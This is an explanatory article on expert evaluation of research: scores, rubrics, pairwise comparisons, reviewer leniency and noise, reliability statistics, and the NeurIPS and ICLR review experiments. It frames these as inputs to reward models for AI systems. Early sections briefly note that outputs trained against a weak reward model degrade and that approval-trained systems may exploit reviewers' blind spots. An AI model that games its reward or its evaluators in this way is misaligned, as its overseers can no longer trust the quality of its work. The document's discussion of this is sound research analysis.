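# Scores, rubrics and pairwise comparisons in expert evaluation of research

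## How an expert's opinion of research becomes a number

In expert evaluation of research, people who know a field judge work in it and record their opinions in a form that others can combine and act on. Journals, conferences, grant panels and prize juries all do this. They mostly use numbers, because somebody has to weigh the opinions of people who read different papers and never spoke to each other.

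A newer use of the practice is in training AI. Suppose a laboratory has a system that has written a batch of research reports on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their makers and users intend. A report may be a paper, a proposal, an experiment plan or any other piece of research being judged. The laboratory wants to train the system to write better reports, using the judgments of a small group of experts who each have time to read a few. It has to decide what to ask the experts and what to do when they disagree.

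This kind of training uses a reward, a number attached to each output. The system produces many outputs, and training makes outputs like the highly rewarded ones more likely. An expert's score could be the reward, but training needs far more judgments than experts can supply. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a language model to plan alignment experiments, and training directly on an expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. (Their "expert" was a stronger language model standing in for a person.) The usual solution is to train a second model, called a reward model, on a limited number of judgments to predict how good an output is, and to use its prediction as the reward. The reward model learns the experts' errors along with their knowledge, and it adds errors of its own. When Ye and Benton trained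 against a weak reward model, the expert's scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred training steps.

### Where no automatic test exists

Some research can be scored without a panel of experts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known faults of language models, such as deception and sycophancy, for which public benchmarks already exist. An agent proposed a training method and applied it to a model. A separate evaluator then ran the benchmarks and calculated how far the method had closed the gap between the model's score before this training and a perfect score, so nobody had to read the agents' write-ups to learn which method scored best. On the seven faults for which experienced researchers also contributed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, although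 the researchers had no chance to revise theirs. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because benchmarks can measure success on them, and contrast them with alignment problems that are hard to supervise.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as a proof or the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. On a fuzzy task, such as working out what a paper's results imply, reasonable experts may differ. Alignment has many fuzzy tasks because nobody can safely observe the answer to its most important question, whether a powerful model will do serious harm once people rely on it. Researchers study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then a person,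 not a benchmark, has to judge how far the results bear on the real question.

Research outside alignment is also hard to verify. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) calls even repeating a published experiment "inherently non-verifiable", especially when the experiment must be scaled down to fit the available computing power. Someone must then decide whether the smaller version is still a fair test of the original claim. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* that the ideal test of a research plan would be to carry it out, but that is slow and expensive, and in medicine it may be dangerous.

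Experts can still be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues single out tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, and argue that a system trained for human approval will end up making the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. They don't measure this effect, but their argument limits what can be concluded from expert opinion. Better scales and statistics can reduce the damage when experts disagree, but they don't correct an error that all the experts share.

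### Three ways of asking

The simplest question to ask an expert is "How good is this experiment plan, from 0 to 100?" The answer is an absolute score, which rates one report on a fixed scale without mentioning another. Ye and Benton's version defined three points on the scale: 0 for a plan that an uninformed outsider might write, 50 for one from a median alignment researcher, and 100 for one from a world-class researcher. The grader had to write a detailed critique before giving the number.

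An absolute score of 80 means that a research plan is good, whatever else is in the batch, and the difference between 80 and 60 is supposed to mean something too. The score doesn't include the reviewer's reasons, which are lost unless the reviewer writes them down separately. It can also lose some of the reviewer's ranking, because most review forms offer only a few possible scores, so two papers the reviewer would rank differently can get the same one. *Integrating Rankings into Quantized Scores in Peer Review* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of the 2016 reviews at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, which found that when one reviewer had read two papers, the two scores were equal more than 30% of the time.

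The level of a score is also only as reliable as the reviewers' shared understanding of the scale, which written definitions do not guarantee. *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* (2021) describes a student paper competition with 63 judges and a definition for every score. One judge gave one paper's analytical results an 8, which the definitions equated with an average published paper in the field's journals. Two others gave the same results a 2, which meant that those journals should reject the paper.

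A rubric is a written list of criteria that are judged separately, with the results either combined or reported side by side. One of the research goals in Goel and colleagues' collection is to design a system that automatically improves the documentation of software tools for language models. The rubric for that goal has ten items, and a typical one amounts to the question "Does the proposed system work without manual intervention?" Another is whether the plan has a way to decide when to stop revising. A plan's score is the share of items it meets.

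A rubric preserves the reasons for a score as long as the answers are kept separate. A reader can see, for example, that a plan failed on the stopping rule and passed on the rest. Adding up the answers hides those reasons, and two plans with quite different faults may both score seven out of ten. A plan also gets no credit for a merit that the rubric doesn't list. The total is a less reliable measure of quality than it looks, because Goel and colleagues use a different list for each research goal, and seven out of ten on an easy list may indicate a weaker plan than five on a demanding one.

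The remaining method is pairwise comparison, which asks a reviewer which of two reports is the better piece of research. A ranking combines many such comparisons, so a reviewer who ranks four reports in effect makes six comparisons. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built a reward model on this format, reasoning that comparing two research ideas is easier than scoring one. The model is trained to pick the paper with more citations from two titles and abstracts, so its training labels come from citation counts rather than a panel's opinion.

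A pairwise comparison shows which of two reports an expert prefers, but not by how much, though a large set of comparisons can give some idea of the distances. It also does not show whether either report is any good. Liu and colleagues give the example of one reviewer who would strongly accept two papers and another who would strongly reject two. If their reviews are recorded only as rankings, they look the same. Comparisons do protect against differences in severity, because a harsh reviewer is harsh on both reports and this cancels out when they are compared.

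Comparing items directly can rank them more accurately than scoring them and sorting the scores, even though a ranking can't be turned back into scores. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave paid online workers either a scoring or a comparing version of the same task. Workers asked which of two distances between cities was longer were wrong 17% of the time. When other workers estimated the distances as numbers and the researchers sorted the estimates, the error was 46%. So people do not seem to compare by scoring each item and subtracting. When the task was rating advertising taglines, which has no correct answer, workers disagreed almost equally in the two versions. It is doubtful how much of this carries over to research. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, hold that comparisons lose their advantage in speed and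 consistency in work like peer review, where a reviewer spends real time on every item.

### What goes into a score

Most methods for handling scores start from one simple model:

score = latent quality + leniency + noise

In symbols, the score that reviewer *j* gives to report *i* is

$$s_{ij} = q_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

Latent quality, $q_i$, is the report's unobserved quality, which the score is taken to measure with error. Leniency, $b_j$, is a reviewer's constant tendency to score above or below other reviewers of the same work, so it is negative for a harsh reviewer. Noise, $e_{ij}$, is whatever remains of that reviewer's score for that report after quality and leniency are accounted for. If a report of quality 6 goes to a reviewer with a leniency of +2, and the noise is −1, the score is 7.

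The model goes back at least to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who used it for trials of crop treatments. *Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2015) builds on it for panels in which no assessor can read everything. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence applied it to the 2014 NeurIPS conference, whose program they had chaired.

"Noise" is a slightly misleading name for the last term, because Cortes and Lawrence treat it as the reviewer's own view of the paper, which may come from a different expertise or perspective. In their data, it varied about as much as quality did. Part of it is inconsistency. In a second experiment by Ye and Benton, on short stories, the model that played the expert graded each task several times independently, and its scores on a single task had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100.

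In the model, "quality" means only the part of the score that reviewers have in common. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both select papers by the number of references, which would make their decisions consistent but wrong.

A single report cannot show which term is responsible for a disagreement. A judge who gave an 8 where two colleagues gave a 2 may be generous to everyone, or may have seen something in that one paper. Separating the two explanations requires comparing the judge's scores on other papers with those of other judges, so the organizers must record who gave which score. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, analyzed nine years of public reviews from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, but did not link any reviewer's scores across papers, so the analysis counts leniency as part of the noise.

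Under the model, a reviewer's severity is also the same all along the scale. Wang and Shah give an example that roughly fits this assumption, in which one reviewer never scores below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and another never scores above 0.4. In their second example, which does not fit, one reviewer's 0.2 is equivalent to another's 0.1, but the first reviewer's 0.3 is equivalent to the second's 0.9, so no constant shift can reconcile their scores. Any difference in how reviewers map quality to numbers is called miscalibration, and leniency is its simplest form. Wang and Shah think that real miscalibration is usually messier than the simple models allow.

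### Ordering, placing and deciding

A laboratory may want its scores to show which reports are better than others, how good each one is on some scale, or what to do about them.

Ranking reports requires only the differences in their quality. Placing them on a scale also requires a fixed zero point, which the scores alone cannot provide. MacKay and colleagues show that adding one point to the quality of every report and subtracting one from the leniency of every reviewer leaves the model's predicted scores unchanged, so a panel of harsh reviewers with good reports looks the same as a panel of generous reviewers with poor ones. MacKay and colleagues resolve this by convention, requiring the leniencies to average zero. Shah and colleagues note that pairwise comparisons have the same limitation, since they also determine quality only up to a shift.

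Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, call peer review "an estimation problem before it is a decision problem", and Huang's analysis treats the two problems separately. One part estimates each paper's quality from its scores. A second part describes how the conference turned scores into acceptances. A higher average raised a paper's chances, and disagreement among its reviewers lowered them slightly. A conference with room for more papers could make different decisions from the same estimates.

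Whether the laboratory needs absolute scores or only relative ones depends on its purpose. Some training methods, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), reward an output only relative to others produced for the same task, so adding a constant to all their scores changes nothing. But if the laboratory wants to know whether any of its reports deserves to be published, the constant matters because it could move a report above or below the bar for publication.

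### Six reports and three reviewers

A small hypothetical example shows how much harm differences in reviewers' leniency can do by themselves. Six reports, A to F, have the true qualities listed in the second column of the table, on a scale from 1 to 10. Reviewer 1 scores two points too low, Reviewer 2 scores two points too high, and Reviewer 3 is neutral. Each reviewer reads four reports, each report is read by two reviewers, and the scores contain no random error.

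| Report | True quality | Reviewer 1 (harsh) | Reviewer 2 (lenient) | Reviewer 3 (neutral) | Raw mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 | – | 7 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 3 | – | 5 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 8 | – | 6 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 6 | – | 4 |
| E | 6 | – | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| F | 3 | – | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The laboratory sees the scores and their means but not the true qualities. It would rank E first by mean, although A is better. A drops to a tie with C. B, D and F all have a mean of 4, although their true qualities are 5, 4 and 3.

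Each reviewer puts their four reports in the right order, with the right distances between them, so the errors come from which reviewers read which reports. The harsh and neutral reviewers read A and B, which each lost a point. The lenient and neutral reviewers read E and F, which each gained a point. The harsh and lenient reviewers read C and D, and their errors cancelled out.

Means that put the reports in the wrong order also lead to wrong decisions. If the laboratory accepted every report with a mean of at least 5, it would reject B, and if it lowered the threshold to 4, it would accept F. Used as rewards, the same means would reinforce reports like E more than reports like A, and reports like B no more than reports like F.

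## Measuring how much reviewers disagree

In the example of the six reports, leniency caused all of the disagreement, but a real laboratory sees only that its reviewers gave different scores. A statistical correction can remove most of the differences that come from leniency, but it cannot help when reviewers hold different views of each report. In that case the laboratory needs more reviews or a better question, so it should measure the disagreement before choosing a remedy.

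### Splitting the variation in scores

The standard measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between reports. In the notation of the score model it is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where the three terms are the variances of latent quality, leniency and noise. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, note that this is also the correlation between the scores that two independent reviewers give to the same report. When *r* is 0, one reviewer's score is no help in guessing the other's.

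The estimate of *r* is *B/(B + W)*, where *W* is the variance of the scores within each report, averaged over all reports, and *B* is an estimate of the variance of quality. *B* equals the variance of the reports' mean scores minus *W/n*, where *n* is the number of reviews per report. Subtracting *W/n* corrects for chance, since even equally good reports would have slightly different means.

For the six reports, *W* is 4 and the variance of the means is 1.77. Subtracting 4/2 from that variance gives −0.23, which is treated as zero, so the estimated reliability is zero even though every reviewer put their reports in the right order. This version of the calculation counts differences in leniency as noise, and six reports are far too few for a stable estimate.

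An analyst who knows which reviewer gave which score can estimate the three variances separately. Cortes and Lawrence analysed about 6,000 scores from NeurIPS 2014, given on a ten-point scale, and found a variance of 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for noise. One review therefore had a reliability of 1.28/2.79, or 0.46. Removing leniency completely would have raised this to 0.50, about the same gain as collecting a fifth more reviews. This would have been useful, but most of the disagreement would have remained.

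The noise is harder to break down. Asking the same reviewer again later would show how much of it is inconsistency. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* treats this consistency over time as a separate kind of reliability, test-retest. It is also hard to predict which reviewers will differ in opinion. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. They found that most of the effects of reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise, the research area and other factors on disagreement were small.

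### How many reviews are enough

Averaging *k* independent reviews leaves the variance of quality as it was and divides the rest by *k*. The reliability of the mean follows from the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, applied this to 8,655 submissions to ICLR 2025, leaving out those that authors had withdrawn. One review had a reliability of 0.327. The average paper had 4.05 reviews, so the mean had a reliability of

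$$\frac{4.05 \times 0.327}{1 + 3.05 \times 0.327} = 0.663$$

Erosheva and colleagues quote a rule of thumb from psychological assessment by which 0.60 to 0.74 is good and 0.75 or more is excellent. Suppose a laboratory wants 0.8. Solving the formula for *k* gives

$$k = \frac{R(1-r)}{r(1-R)}$$

and with *r* at 0.327 the answer is 8.2, so each report needs nine reviews.

That answer depends heavily on *r*, which a small pilot cannot estimate precisely. One of Erosheva and colleagues' data sets has 72 grant proposals with three reviews each, which would be a large pilot for most laboratories. The estimate of *r* from these reviews was 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.52. Reaching 0.8 would take four reviews if *r* were 0.52 and fifteen if it were 0.22.

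### After the reviewers have talked

Huang and Zhou's ICLR figure of 0.327 almost certainly describes scores after authors had replied to reviews and reviewers had discussed the papers, because, as Huang notes, the public site overwrites the earlier scores. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) compares archived scores from before and after this stage. In 2025, two reviews of the same paper correlated 0.15 before and 0.33 after, again without withdrawn papers. At 0.15, the mean of four reviews has a reliability of only 0.41, and reaching 0.8 takes 23 reviews instead of nine.

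The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that reviewers make errors independently, so that the errors tend to cancel when scores are averaged. If one reviewer talks the others into a mistake, averaging does not remove it, and the formula treats the shared mistake as quality. But discussion can also correct mistakes, as when an author shows that a reviewer misread a proof, and then the higher agreement is a real improvement.

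Scores alone can't show which of these happened, but the pattern of changes at ICLR gives some reason to suspect conformity. In 2025, reviewers raised 30% of the scores and lowered 1.5%. They raised half of the scores that were more than 2.5 points below the paper's other reviews, but lowered only about one in twenty of those at least 2.5 points above. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated reviewers who changed their scores in this pattern without learning anything new about the papers. The correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.26, which is well over half of the real increase, but the share of chosen papers that belonged among the best 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. The simulation shows what conformity alone could do, but it doesn't rule out that reviewers also learned something from the real discussions.

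Grant review offers a more direct test. In *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) divided 42 experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health into four panels that worked from the same 25 applications. Three members of a panel scored each application before the meeting, and the panel then discussed the best-rated half. Discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between them. Pier and colleagues had expected the panels to converge. They trace part of the divergence to discussions of what a score means, in which each panel in effect settled on its own scale. A laboratory that lets its experts confer should therefore record their scores first and use those scores to estimate reliability.

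### Reviewing the same papers twice

Repeating the review with different people is the surest way to learn how much a decision depends on the reviewers. NeurIPS has done this twice. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference had 9,122 submissions, and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). They copied a random tenth of the papers and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair, the senior researcher who recommends a decision. Submitting authors knew about the experiment, but the committees did not.

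| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| The same, if both committees had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

About a quarter of all decisions changed, but about half of the acceptances did. The two figures differ because most papers were rejected twice, which counts as agreement in the first figure and is left out of the second. The 2021 total also includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Huang calculates that the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers. The 2014 experiment was small, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would confirm anywhere from 38% to a little over 60%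 of acceptances.

Many of the split decisions in 2021 were on borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews. In 48% of responses, the chairs said the paper could have gone either way, and in another 45% they stood by their own committee's decision. In some cases one committee had found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

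The two committees disagreed most about which papers to select for special presentation. They picked 29 and 25, with only three in common. These choices also took into account how many people a paper would interest, so they were not based on quality alone. Still, Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. If so, a laboratory that rewards only its few best reports would have the same problem.

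In 2021, the correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it, so discussion hardly increased their agreement. Some authors had replied only to the committee that gave the better scores, which may have kept the two committees' scores different. Because the committees never conferred, their correlation is also a fairer starting point for the Spearman–Brown formula. From 0.586, Huang calculates a reliability of 0.26 for one review if committees had four reviewers, or 0.32 if they had three. A mean score with a reliability of 0.8 would then need twelve reviews in the first case and nine in the second.

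### Simulated reruns of ICLR

ICLR has not run such an experiment, but Arbuzov and colleagues estimated the result of one from public ratings. For each year from 2023 to 2027, they fitted a model of latent quality and reviewer error to the first-round scores. They then used each fitted model to simulate a conference, accepted the top 32% of papers by average score, and repeated the review with new reviewers.

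| ICLR | Papers reviewed | Correlation between two reviews | Accepted list that survives fresh reviewers | Papers in the top tenth that are rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 56.4% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 54.3% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 53.6% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 52.4% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 47.0% | 25% |

Accepting papers at random would preserve 32% of the list. The correlations are for reviewers' underlying opinions, before reviewers fit them to the few levels on the form, and they include withdrawn papers where the records allow. Equivalently, the variance of reviewer error rose from 2.7 to 4.2 times the variance of quality.

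These reruns are simulations that accept papers by their average first-round scores and break ties at random, whereas ICLR's area chairs decide after a discussion. The 2027 scores come from an early snapshot with only about three reviews per paper. This shortage of reviews and a new four-level scale explain most of that year's drop. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that restoring the previous year's 3.9 reviews per paper would take about fifty years of reviewers' working time and raise the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% only from 58.5% to 60.8%.

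Huang's simulations from final scores for 2017 to 2025 imply that new reviewers would change 20% to 25% of decisions, with no robust trend. These figures probably understate disagreement. For the decided papers with four reviewers each at NeurIPS 2021, Huang's method predicts a disagreement rate of 21.9%, but the rate in the experiment was 26.6%.

Reviewers of the same paper differed no more in 2025 than in 2023, so careless reviewing doesn't seem to explain the decline in first-round reliability. The variance of scores within a paper fell by about a tenth, from 2.27 to 2.05, while the variance between papers fell by about a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, as high scores became rarer. Either the papers had become more alike or reviewers had become less willing to call one outstanding, and we can't tell which from the scores.

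### When all the reports are strong

Because reliability is a ratio, it depends on which reports are in the sample. If the reports are all about equally good, even small reviewer errors will outweigh the differences in quality, and reliability will be low. Statisticians call this range restriction.

The best-known result on grant review comes from a 2018 study by Pier and colleagues, who collected 83 ratings from 43 reviewers of 25 NIH applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers, with an estimated reliability of zero and a confidence interval up to 0.14. But all 25 projects had won funding, some only after revision, which Erosheva and colleagues equate with roughly the top 18% of applications. The study is therefore not the proof that peer review is completely arbitrary that other writers have taken it to be.

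Erosheva and colleagues studied the scores that a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications of every quality received before any panel discussion. A single review had a reliability of 0.34, and the mean of three reviews had 0.61. When they excluded roughly the worst-scoring third, the estimated reliability for the rest fell to zero or nearly zero. Their method caused some of this decline, because they selected applications by the same scores whose agreement they then measured. Applications with unluckily harsh reviewers had been removed, which made the remaining averages look more alike than the applications were.

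A rough calculation that avoids this problem still explains most of Pier's result. If quality follows a bell curve, the best 18% of applications have only about a fifth of the whole pool's variance in quality. Even if reviewers judged these applications just as well as the whole pool, a reliability of 0.34 would fall to about 0.1, which is inside Pier's confidence interval. Real panels select less precisely, so the true fall would be smaller. Erosheva and colleagues add that with two or three reviews per proposal, the usual estimation methods can return exactly zero when the true value is higher.

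*Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* reports a similar drop in a real two-stage competition. The reliability of ratings was 0.54 in the first stage and 0.25 in the second, which admitted only 34.7% of the applicants. The second stage also used different criteria, so range restriction may not fully explain the drop. At ICLR 2025, excluding withdrawn papers, which mostly had low scores, lowered the correlation between two first-round reviews from 0.19 to 0.15.

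Erosheva and colleagues are right that zero reliability among strong proposals does not make reviewing arbitrary in general. But the lower figure is the relevant one for a funder that has already discarded the weak proposals and must choose among the strong ones. The same is true for a laboratory whose system improves with training. As its bad reports disappear, reliability will fall even if the experts judge as well as before, so a pilot on the early reports will overstate the reliability of later scores.

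### Agreement and accuracy

Scores are valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure. Reviewers can agree on scores that aren't valid, as the imagined committees that counted references did. If all the reviewers in one research area are harsh, the work in that area will look worse than it is.

Low reliability limits validity, because a noisy average score can't closely follow anything else. Its correlation with another measure can be at most the square root of its reliability. Huang and Zhou put this limit at 0.815 for the ICLR 2025 averages, so even a perfect judge of latent quality would not match the scores exactly. If discussion has inflated the reliability, the real limit is lower.

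Testing validity requires an outside measure of quality, and researchers mostly use citations. Cortes and Lawrence looked up the 2014 NeurIPS papers seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at recognizing poor papers and bad at recognizing good ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

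The review form also asked whether a paper was likely to have a major impact and how confident the reviewer was. The answers that the two committees agreed on most were not the ones that best predicted citations.

| Reviewers' answer | Correlation between the two committees | Correlation with citations, accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Likely impact | 0.27 | 0.16 |
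| Confidence in the review | 0.39 | 0.25 |

Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers, which also attract more citations. The conference had selected papers largely by their quality scores, so range restriction weakened the correlation between quality scores and citations more than it weakened the other correlations. The same caution applies to Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016). *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reports that scores poorly predicted the later productivity of 102,740 funded grants, all of which had placed in the top 20%. Citations are also an imperfect standard because they depend on a topic's popularity as well as the quality of the work.

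An experiment can test for bias without an outside measure by changing something that should not affect the scores. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) did this at NeurIPS 2022 with ratings of reviews rather than papers. They lengthened ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 by adding repetition and filler, then randomly assigned 458 researchers to rate either an original or a padded version. The padded versions scored about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. Measuring agreement among the evaluators would not reveal this bias.

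## Choosing a rating scale

Some of the disagreement between reviewers comes from the form they fill in. It has only a few possible scores, and reviewers often use only some of them, which is called score compression. When scores bunch at the top of the scale, this is called a ceiling effect, and the scores no longer distinguish the best reports from one another.

A laboratory designing a form has to decide how many levels to offer, what each one means, whether to include a neutral middle, and how many levels to reserve for the best work. These decisions are much easier to change at the start than later, because scores from two different scales are hard to compare.

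### How many levels

Visscher and Yengo (2023), in *The effect of the scale of grant scoring on ranking accuracy*, calculated how much information a limited number of levels loses. In their model, a reviewer's opinion is a point on a continuous scale, made up of the report's quality and a random error. The form divides that scale into *k* intervals, and the reviewer reports only which interval the opinion falls in. With the dividing points in the best places, the correlation *c* between the recorded score and the opinion is roughly

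$$c \approx 1 - 0.7\,k^{-1.7}$$

The form therefore lowers the reliability of one review from $r$ to $c^2 r$. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of the mean of several reviews, and the square root of that reliability is the mean's correlation with quality. The last column of the table shows this correlation for four reviews, each with a reliability of one third, which is close to several of the estimates for conferences and grant panels.

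| Levels | Correlation of one score with the reviewer's opinion | Correlation of the mean of four scores with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.798 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.958 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.976 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.987 | 0.81 |
| Continuous | 1 | 0.82 |

A two-level scale does much worse than a five-level one, but adding more levels beyond five helps little. Adding a fifth reviewer on the five-level scale raises the last figure from 0.80 to 0.83, which is higher than four reviewers could reach even on a continuous scale.

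The model assumes that reviewers can use any number of levels equally well, but researchers who study rating scales disagree about whether this is true. *Continuous Rating Scale Analytics (CoRSA)* cites some who found that too many levels distract people and make their ratings less reliable, and others who hold that finer scales measure more accurately. NIH's *Improving Scoring & Transparency Scale* agrees with the first group and says that reliability stops rising at about nine levels. A scale with seven to ten levels therefore looks safe.

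### What the levels mean

NIH defines its scores by the quality of the application. On its nine-point scale, where 1 is best, a 3 is "excellent", meaning very strong with only some minor weaknesses, which NIH defines as ones the applicant could easily fix. From 2023 to 2025, ICLR instead defined its scores by whether a paper should be accepted. Reviewers gave a 5 to a paper that fell just short of acceptance, a 6 to one that was just good enough, and an 8 to one that clearly deserved acceptance. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, combined the two approaches in 2026. Its 5 is labelled "Accept" and is meant for sound work that matters a great deal to one part of AI, or at least a fair amount to several.

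A label that refers to a decision is easy to understand, but the reviewer has to guess where the threshold will be, which depends on the other submissions and the number of places. Such a label may also tempt reviewers to choose the outcome first and then a score to match. NIH tells reviewers to ignore an application's chances of funding, but suspects that they still consider them. A laboratory that wants to track quality over time is better off with labels that describe the work, because it can then raise its standard for acceptance without changing what a 6 means.

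Even so, Australia's main funder of medical research gives its assessors several pages of descriptions and they still differ, as Visscher and Yengo note.

A scale with an odd number of levels can have a neutral middle. ICML and ICLR both use an even number, so an undecided reviewer has to lean one way. That helps the area chair if the reviewer has a slight preference, but adds noise if the reviewer is choosing more or less at random. ICML also asks reviewers to use its two middle levels, "weak accept" and "weak reject", sparingly. Two reviewers with almost the same opinion of a borderline paper might then give it a 2 and a 5. A laboratory that averages several scores has less reason to force a choice, and a neutral level does little harm as long as the threshold for acceptance doesn't fall inside it.

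The number of levels on the form can also be misleading, because reviewers may hardly use some of them. The top rating on ICLR's six-level scale, a 10, made up about 0.4% of ratings in 2023 and 0.2% in 2025, so in practice the upper end was a single level, the 8. A nearly empty top level leaves room for better work, but it doesn't separate the good reports already in the pool. A form needs several levels in the range where most of the reports lie, and a few more above it.

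### Finding compression in the scores

The quickest way to check whether a form is losing information is to count the scores at each level. It is losing information if two levels hold most of the scores, or if the top level holds a large and growing share. The analyst should also count each reviewer's scores separately. If harsh reviewers use only the bottom three levels and lenient ones only the top three, the combined histogram can look well spread even though every reviewer uses just three levels.

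The number of ties at the cutoff shows how much the bunching of scores matters for decisions. The analyst sorts the reports by mean score, finds the mean of the last report to get a place, and counts the reports with exactly that mean. If many reports share it, the people making the selection have to use something other than the scores to choose among them.

The third check is the variance between reports, *B* in the earlier calculation of reliability. If *B* falls while reviewers of the same report differ as much as before, scores are a less reliable guide to how reports compare. A ceiling effect usually reduces the variance within reports too, because all the reviewers of a strong report give it the top score.

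A laboratory can find out whether a fall in *B* comes from the reports or the reviewers by mixing some old reports into a new batch without telling the reviewers. If the old reports' scores are as spread out as they were the first time, the reviewers haven't changed.

The share of identical scores is a poor measure of how well a rating scale works, because reviewers match by chance more often when the scale has fewer levels. At ICLR, the share of papers with unanimous first-round ratings rose from 6.0% in 2025 to 23.7% in 2027, after the conference cut its scale to four levels. Over the same period, the correlation between two ratings of the same paper fell from 0.19 to 0.16.

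### ICLR from 2023 to 2027

ICLR is the best-documented case of compression in research evaluation. Its reviewers used the same form from 2023 to 2025, with the levels 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and Arbuzov and colleagues tracked how reviewers used the scale.

| ICLR, first round | Ratings of 8 | Ratings of 5 or 6 | Ratings of 1 or 3 | Papers with a mean of 6 or more | Variance between papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
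| 2023 | 12.0% | 56% | 31.3% | 20.7% | 0.73 |
| 2024 | 9.9% | 58% | 31.8% | 17.1% | 0.57 |
| 2025 | 7.8% | 59% | 32.6% | 13.3% | 0.49 |

Ratings gathered on both sides of the acceptance threshold and few remained at the top of the scale, so this compression is not a ceiling effect. The number of reviewed papers grew by a factor of 2.4, but the number with a mean rating of at least 6 grew only by about half, from about 1,000 to about 1,520. High ratings became rarer among reviewers at every level of stated confidence, so no single confidence group explains the change.

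The ratings can't show whether outstanding papers had become a smaller share of the pool or reviewers had become reluctant to give an 8. Arbuzov and colleagues think the steady share of low ratings is slight evidence against reviewers simply becoming harsher. They also cite Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), who found that ratings are bunched together in reviews written entirely by AI. Nobody has tested whether such reviews caused the change at ICLR.

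In 2026 ICLR kept six levels but changed their values to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. For 2027 it used four, numbered 1 to 4. Most papers had three reviews by early November 2026, and the model that Arbuzov and colleagues fitted to these ratings implies that 19% were 1s, 57% were 2s, 22% were 3s and fewer than 2% were 4s. Visscher and Yengo's method shows that ratings with this distribution capture about 82% of the variation in reviewers' opinions, compared with about 87% for a four-level scale with well-placed divisions. ICLR lost information by offering few levels, and lost more because more than half of the ratings were 2s.

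Three reviews on four levels can produce only ten different means. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, a conference with these ratings accepted the best 32% of papers by mean score. The cut fell at 2.33, the mean of two 2s and a 3, with 17% of papers above it and 21% exactly on it. Nearly half of the places therefore went to papers drawn at random from the tied group. In the real ratings, 8,557 papers, also 21%, had three reviews with that mean. The cut would fall at 2.33 for any acceptance rate from about 17% to 38%.

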